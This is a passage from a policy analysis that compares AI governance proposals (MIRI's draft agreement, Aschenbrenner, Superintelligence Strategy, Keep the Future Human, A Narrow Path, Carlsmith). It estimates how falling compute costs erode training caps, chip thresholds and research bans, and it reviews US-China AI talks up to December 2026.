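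All the figures assume that nobody changes the limits, although each plan lets someone tighten its rules.

Faster chips do not raise the computing power allowed in an unmonitored cluster if the law limits operations per second rather than the number of chips. MIRI's draft agreement defines its limit of 16 H100s as 15,840 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so an owner could keep only eight chips that are twice as fast without monitoring.

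But the price of such a cluster falls. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If computing power per dollar doubles every two to two and a half years, the same speed will cost between $16,000 and $31,000 in 2035. Many more people could then afford a cluster just below the limit, and combining several would also cost less. MIRI's ban on research into better chips is meant to slow this fall in price as well.

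### Using a short lead

Falling compute requirements threaten Aschenbrenner's plan least in one respect, because he asked for a lead of only one year at minimum. A rival that has a tenth of the leader's compute and knows the same methods could reproduce the leader's ability after 2.1 years at the threefold annual rate, or 1.3 years at the sixfold rate. At the 20-fold catch-up rate, the lead lasts nine months, which is less than his minimum but more than the one or two months he thought would leave no margin.

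The greater difficulty is using the lead to delay. Aschenbrenner suggested that the leader could delay for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion. With the tenfold speedup that Hendrycks and his co-authors describe, a rival that had also automated its research would make five years of ordinary progress in that time. The delay is therefore safe only if the rival has not reached the same stage.

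*Superintelligence Strategy* objects that rivals would not wait for a central American project to succeed. The project would be visible from satellites and vulnerable to attack, and China would have reason to act first. Even if the project succeeded, Aschenbrenner's open-ended bargain with other countries would work only if the United States could control the superintelligence it used for enforcement.

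### Deterring states and denying terrorists

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the standoff between superpowers to end in inspections and a supervised project, so it has to last only as long as the negotiations. Barnett and Scher thought the threat of sabotage could work as a deterrent while frontier training needed many thousands of chips, because rivals could see and damage projects of that size. Training a model to the ability reached with 10^26 operations would at first take 100,000 H100s running for a month. That number would fall to 1,000 after 4.2 years if the computation needed fell threefold each year, or after 2.6 years if it fell sixfold.

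That may be too little time for a treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before signing the START nuclear arms treaty in 1991, according to MIRI's draft. That treaty covered missiles and bombers, which are easier to count than secret training runs. An informal understanding could come faster, and Hendrycks and his co-authors expect states to accept transparency sooner if it protects their data centers from attack.

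The controls on terrorists that Hendrycks and colleagues propose have to last until defenses are ready, which by their own account could take a very long time. They write that operators of power grids and water systems sometimes leave software flaws unrepaired for years or decades, because the systems cannot stop running or the software's maker no longer exists, and that many viruses still have no cure. After 2.6 to 4.2 years, a terrorist group that could get 1,000 H100s for a month could train the ability in our example, well before the slowest of those defenses was in place.

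This is a reason to start on the defenses now, but the chip controls are still useful, because most terrorist groups have neither 1,000 H100s nor people who can train a leading model.

### Lowering the cap

Aguirre would let an international agency lower the cap as the compute needed for a given ability falls. At the threefold rate, the agency would have to cut the cap to a third of its level each year to hold abilities constant. A cap that started at 10^27 FLOP would reach 10^24 after 6.3 years, or after 3.9 years at the sixfold rate.

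At that point the chip controls would no longer support the cap, because a cluster just below the threshold for remote permission in Keep the Future Human can perform 10^24 operations in a month. The agency would have to lower the threshold for chip controls too, which would bring many smaller owners under the controls. Four to six years would still give the agency useful time to extend the controls to smaller clusters.

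Lowering thresholds alone cannot sustain the 20-year halt in *A Narrow Path*. If the compute needed for an ability falls threefold a year, it falls by a factor of about 3.5 billion over 20 years. To keep up, the licensing threshold would have to drop from 10^25 FLOP to about 3 × 10^15, which a single H100 performs in about three seconds at peak speed. Long before then, almost anyone who trained a small model would need a license. Unless progress slowed greatly for some other reason, the halt would depend mostly on the plan's other safeguards, including its ban on AI that develops AI.

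Past treaties offer little precedent for limits that must keep falling. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and that limit did not need to fall because an explosion of that size is as powerful now as it was then. Arms reduction treaties did set limits below existing stocks. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the United States and other powers scrap dozens of large warships, but those countries knew when they signed what they would have to give up, whereas a country that accepts a falling cap cannot know how low the cap will go.

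MIRI's draft also notes that countries have never amended the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty or the Outer Space Treaty. Any plan that depends on lowering its thresholds therefore has to let an agency change them without amending the treaty. Aguirre and MIRI both allow this, though MIRI gives the United States and China a veto.

### Stopping the research

MIRI proposes a research ban to slow the fall in the compute needed to train a model of a given ability. For a long halt, the ban would have to be very effective, though not perfect. The table shows how much of the yearly progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, the ban would have to prevent to keep the compute needed to match a 10^26 FLOP model above each limit.

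| Goal | If progress is threefold without a ban | If progress is sixfold without a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^24 FLOP for 5 years | 16% | 49% |
| Above 10^24 FLOP for 20 years | 79% | 87% |
| Above 10^22 FLOP for 20 years | 58% | 74% |

A ban that prevented half of all progress would roughly achieve the five-year goal even at the faster rate. That seems possible if governments stopped funding and publication and most researchers obeyed the law. Preventing four fifths of progress for two decades is much harder, particularly once AI systems can do the research.

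MIRI wants a long halt because nobody knows how hard alignment is. The draft agreement says leaders could end the halt early if they came to think a shorter one was enough. That is reasonable, but leaving out an end date doesn't make the ban any easier to enforce in its fifteenth year than in its fifth. It is much safer to expect a halt of five or ten years than one of several decades.

MIRI's plan can also combine its research ban with lower thresholds. If the ban slowed progress from threefold to 1.73-fold a year, half the pace on a logarithmic scale, the training compute needed for the ability would fall to 10^24 FLOP after 8.4 years. Lowering the cap to 10^23 FLOP before then would add another 4.2 years. The chip limit would still need revisiting, because 16 H100s can perform 10^23 operations in a little over ten weeks.

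### MIRI's own comparison

Six months before MIRI published its draft, Barnett and Scher compared four futures and rated the risks in each. Their "US National Project" draws on Aschenbrenner and on Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. "Threat of Sabotage" resembles the deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy*, and "Light-Touch" means private development with little regulation. One of the risks, "bad lock-in", is that harmful values or conditions become permanent, for example under a stable global dictatorship.

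| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Barnett and Scher are not neutral, since MIRI campaigns for the halt they rate best. The ratings are their own judgments, and they acknowledge that they may have misrepresented other people's plans. They also list serious drawbacks of a halt, which they call difficult to implement and "not a complete strategy".

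The low rating for war is the least convincing. The draft agreement they both later worked on permits military strikes against data centers, including those of countries that never signed. A halt might well reduce the risk of war if every great power wanted it, but imposing it on a great power could start a war.

The table also doesn't show how long each plan would last. A halt that lasts for decades may deserve its low rating for loss of control, but one that fails after three years leaves the world with more chips and little more safety research. Duration matters for sabotage too, which is why Barnett and Scher ask how a standoff could turn into an agreement with inspections.

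### Whether temporary control is worth its cost

If most of these limits will last only a few years, one might doubt that they are worth having. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, argues that they can be. Making each generation of AI safe takes time, even if AI does most of the safety research, so limited or temporary restraint can make a significant difference. Carlsmith thinks some opponents of restraint never face this point. If they admit that humanity might survive only by slowing down, their position for that case amounts to "our plan is to die". (Carlsmith works at Anthropic, which any such limit would affect, but writes independently of the company.)

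Carlsmith is most confident about "building the brakes", meaning that governments should prepare the means to slow AI down before deciding whether to use them. Barnett and Scher call the same idea an "Off Switch" and think people who do not expect a catastrophe could also support it.

A common objection is that rivals will race whatever they agree. Carlsmith answers with an example in which two countries could build superintelligence:

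- If your country builds it first, the chance of extinction is 50 percent.
- If the other country builds it first, the chance is 60 percent.
- If neither rushes, the eventual chance is 10 percent.

A country has a reason to rush if its rival is rushing. But if the rival is holding back, rushing would add 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, so the country would probably hold back too. Even without altruism, both could hold back if each believed that the danger was real and that the other would wait, though Carlsmith accepts that real leaders may believe neither.

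This argument depends on how long the delay lasts, because the 10 percent figure assumes that going slowly makes AI much safer. Suppose both countries expect the limit to fail after three years, and expect the safety work done by then to reduce the risk only to 45 percent. Rushing would then add just five points of risk, which a government might accept for the chance to win. Limits that look temporary are therefore harder to keep, even while they still work.

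Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a moratorium would hold, because armed forces want many of the abilities that would trigger one, such as hacking. They also expect that, without a way to verify compliance, each side would suspect the other of working in secret and continue its own work. MIRI's later draft addresses part of this with inspectors in data centers and a right to use force, but armed forces would still want those abilities.

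Even a limit that works can do harm. Carlsmith worries most that international restraint may concentrate power in the bodies that run it and may give authoritarian governments an advantage. A badly designed limit could also cause a political backlash without making anyone safer.

Another problem is the "overhang", the progress that builds up while a limit is in force. If methods kept improving at the threefold rate during a five-year cap, the first run of 10^26 FLOP after it ended would match one that needs about 2.4 × 10^28 today. People would face five years of improvements at once, a 243-fold jump, or about 7,800-fold at the sixfold rate. A research ban that held progress to 1.26-fold would reduce the jump to about threefold, so MIRI's plan has less of this problem than a cap alone. Ending any cap gradually would also help.

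Carlsmith concludes that people should try hard to gain the ability to restrain AI, but that the drawbacks of the available options could sometimes outweigh the benefits, even if misaligned AI remained a serious danger. Carlsmith also opposes abandoning technical safety work to campaign for a halt. This follows from the argument about time, because a pause achieves little if nobody uses it to make AI safer.

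### What governments had taken up by December 2026

Neither the United States nor China has adopted a training cap or a ban on AI research. Congress has focused on keeping advanced chips away from China. Of its pending bills, the Chip Security Act is closest to the plans in this comparison, since *Superintelligence Strategy* also includes location checks and audits.

The committee's text of the act, which Rehman quotes, calls for "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted" but does not cover how an owner uses the chip. The first checks must use techniques that are feasible on the day the act becomes law, so this requirement will not become stricter as the technology improves.

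Support for these bills comes mainly from concern about China. IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) describes a survey in which 57 percent of Americans favored strict limits on selling the most advanced AI chips to China and 36 percent opposed them. Senator Jim Banks cited the survey when he urged the Senate to pass the export controls, including his own SI Overwatch bill. The survey suggests that Americans support keeping a lead over China, as Aschenbrenner wanted, but it is weak evidence that they support limits on American companies.

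The talks with China have moved faster than the legislation. At a summit in Beijing in May, the two governments agreed to new discussions of AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026). Former American officials told Chow that the talks could give Washington useful insight into China's progress and vulnerabilities. The two sides held a round of talks in September, alongside trade negotiations. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily 2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive, but *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg 2026) noted that President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the time.

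Later that month, after Xi Jinping visited the United States, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The governments also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, but the talks have not led either country to adopt a training cap or a research ban.

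These are early steps on the route that MIRI's draft lays out, which starts with transparency and confidence-building measures and reaches a training cap only later. The delay would make the cap less restrictive. By the same formula, if the two countries adopted a cap of 10^24 FLOP at the end of 2028, it would permit models that take between 9 × 10^24 and 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train today.
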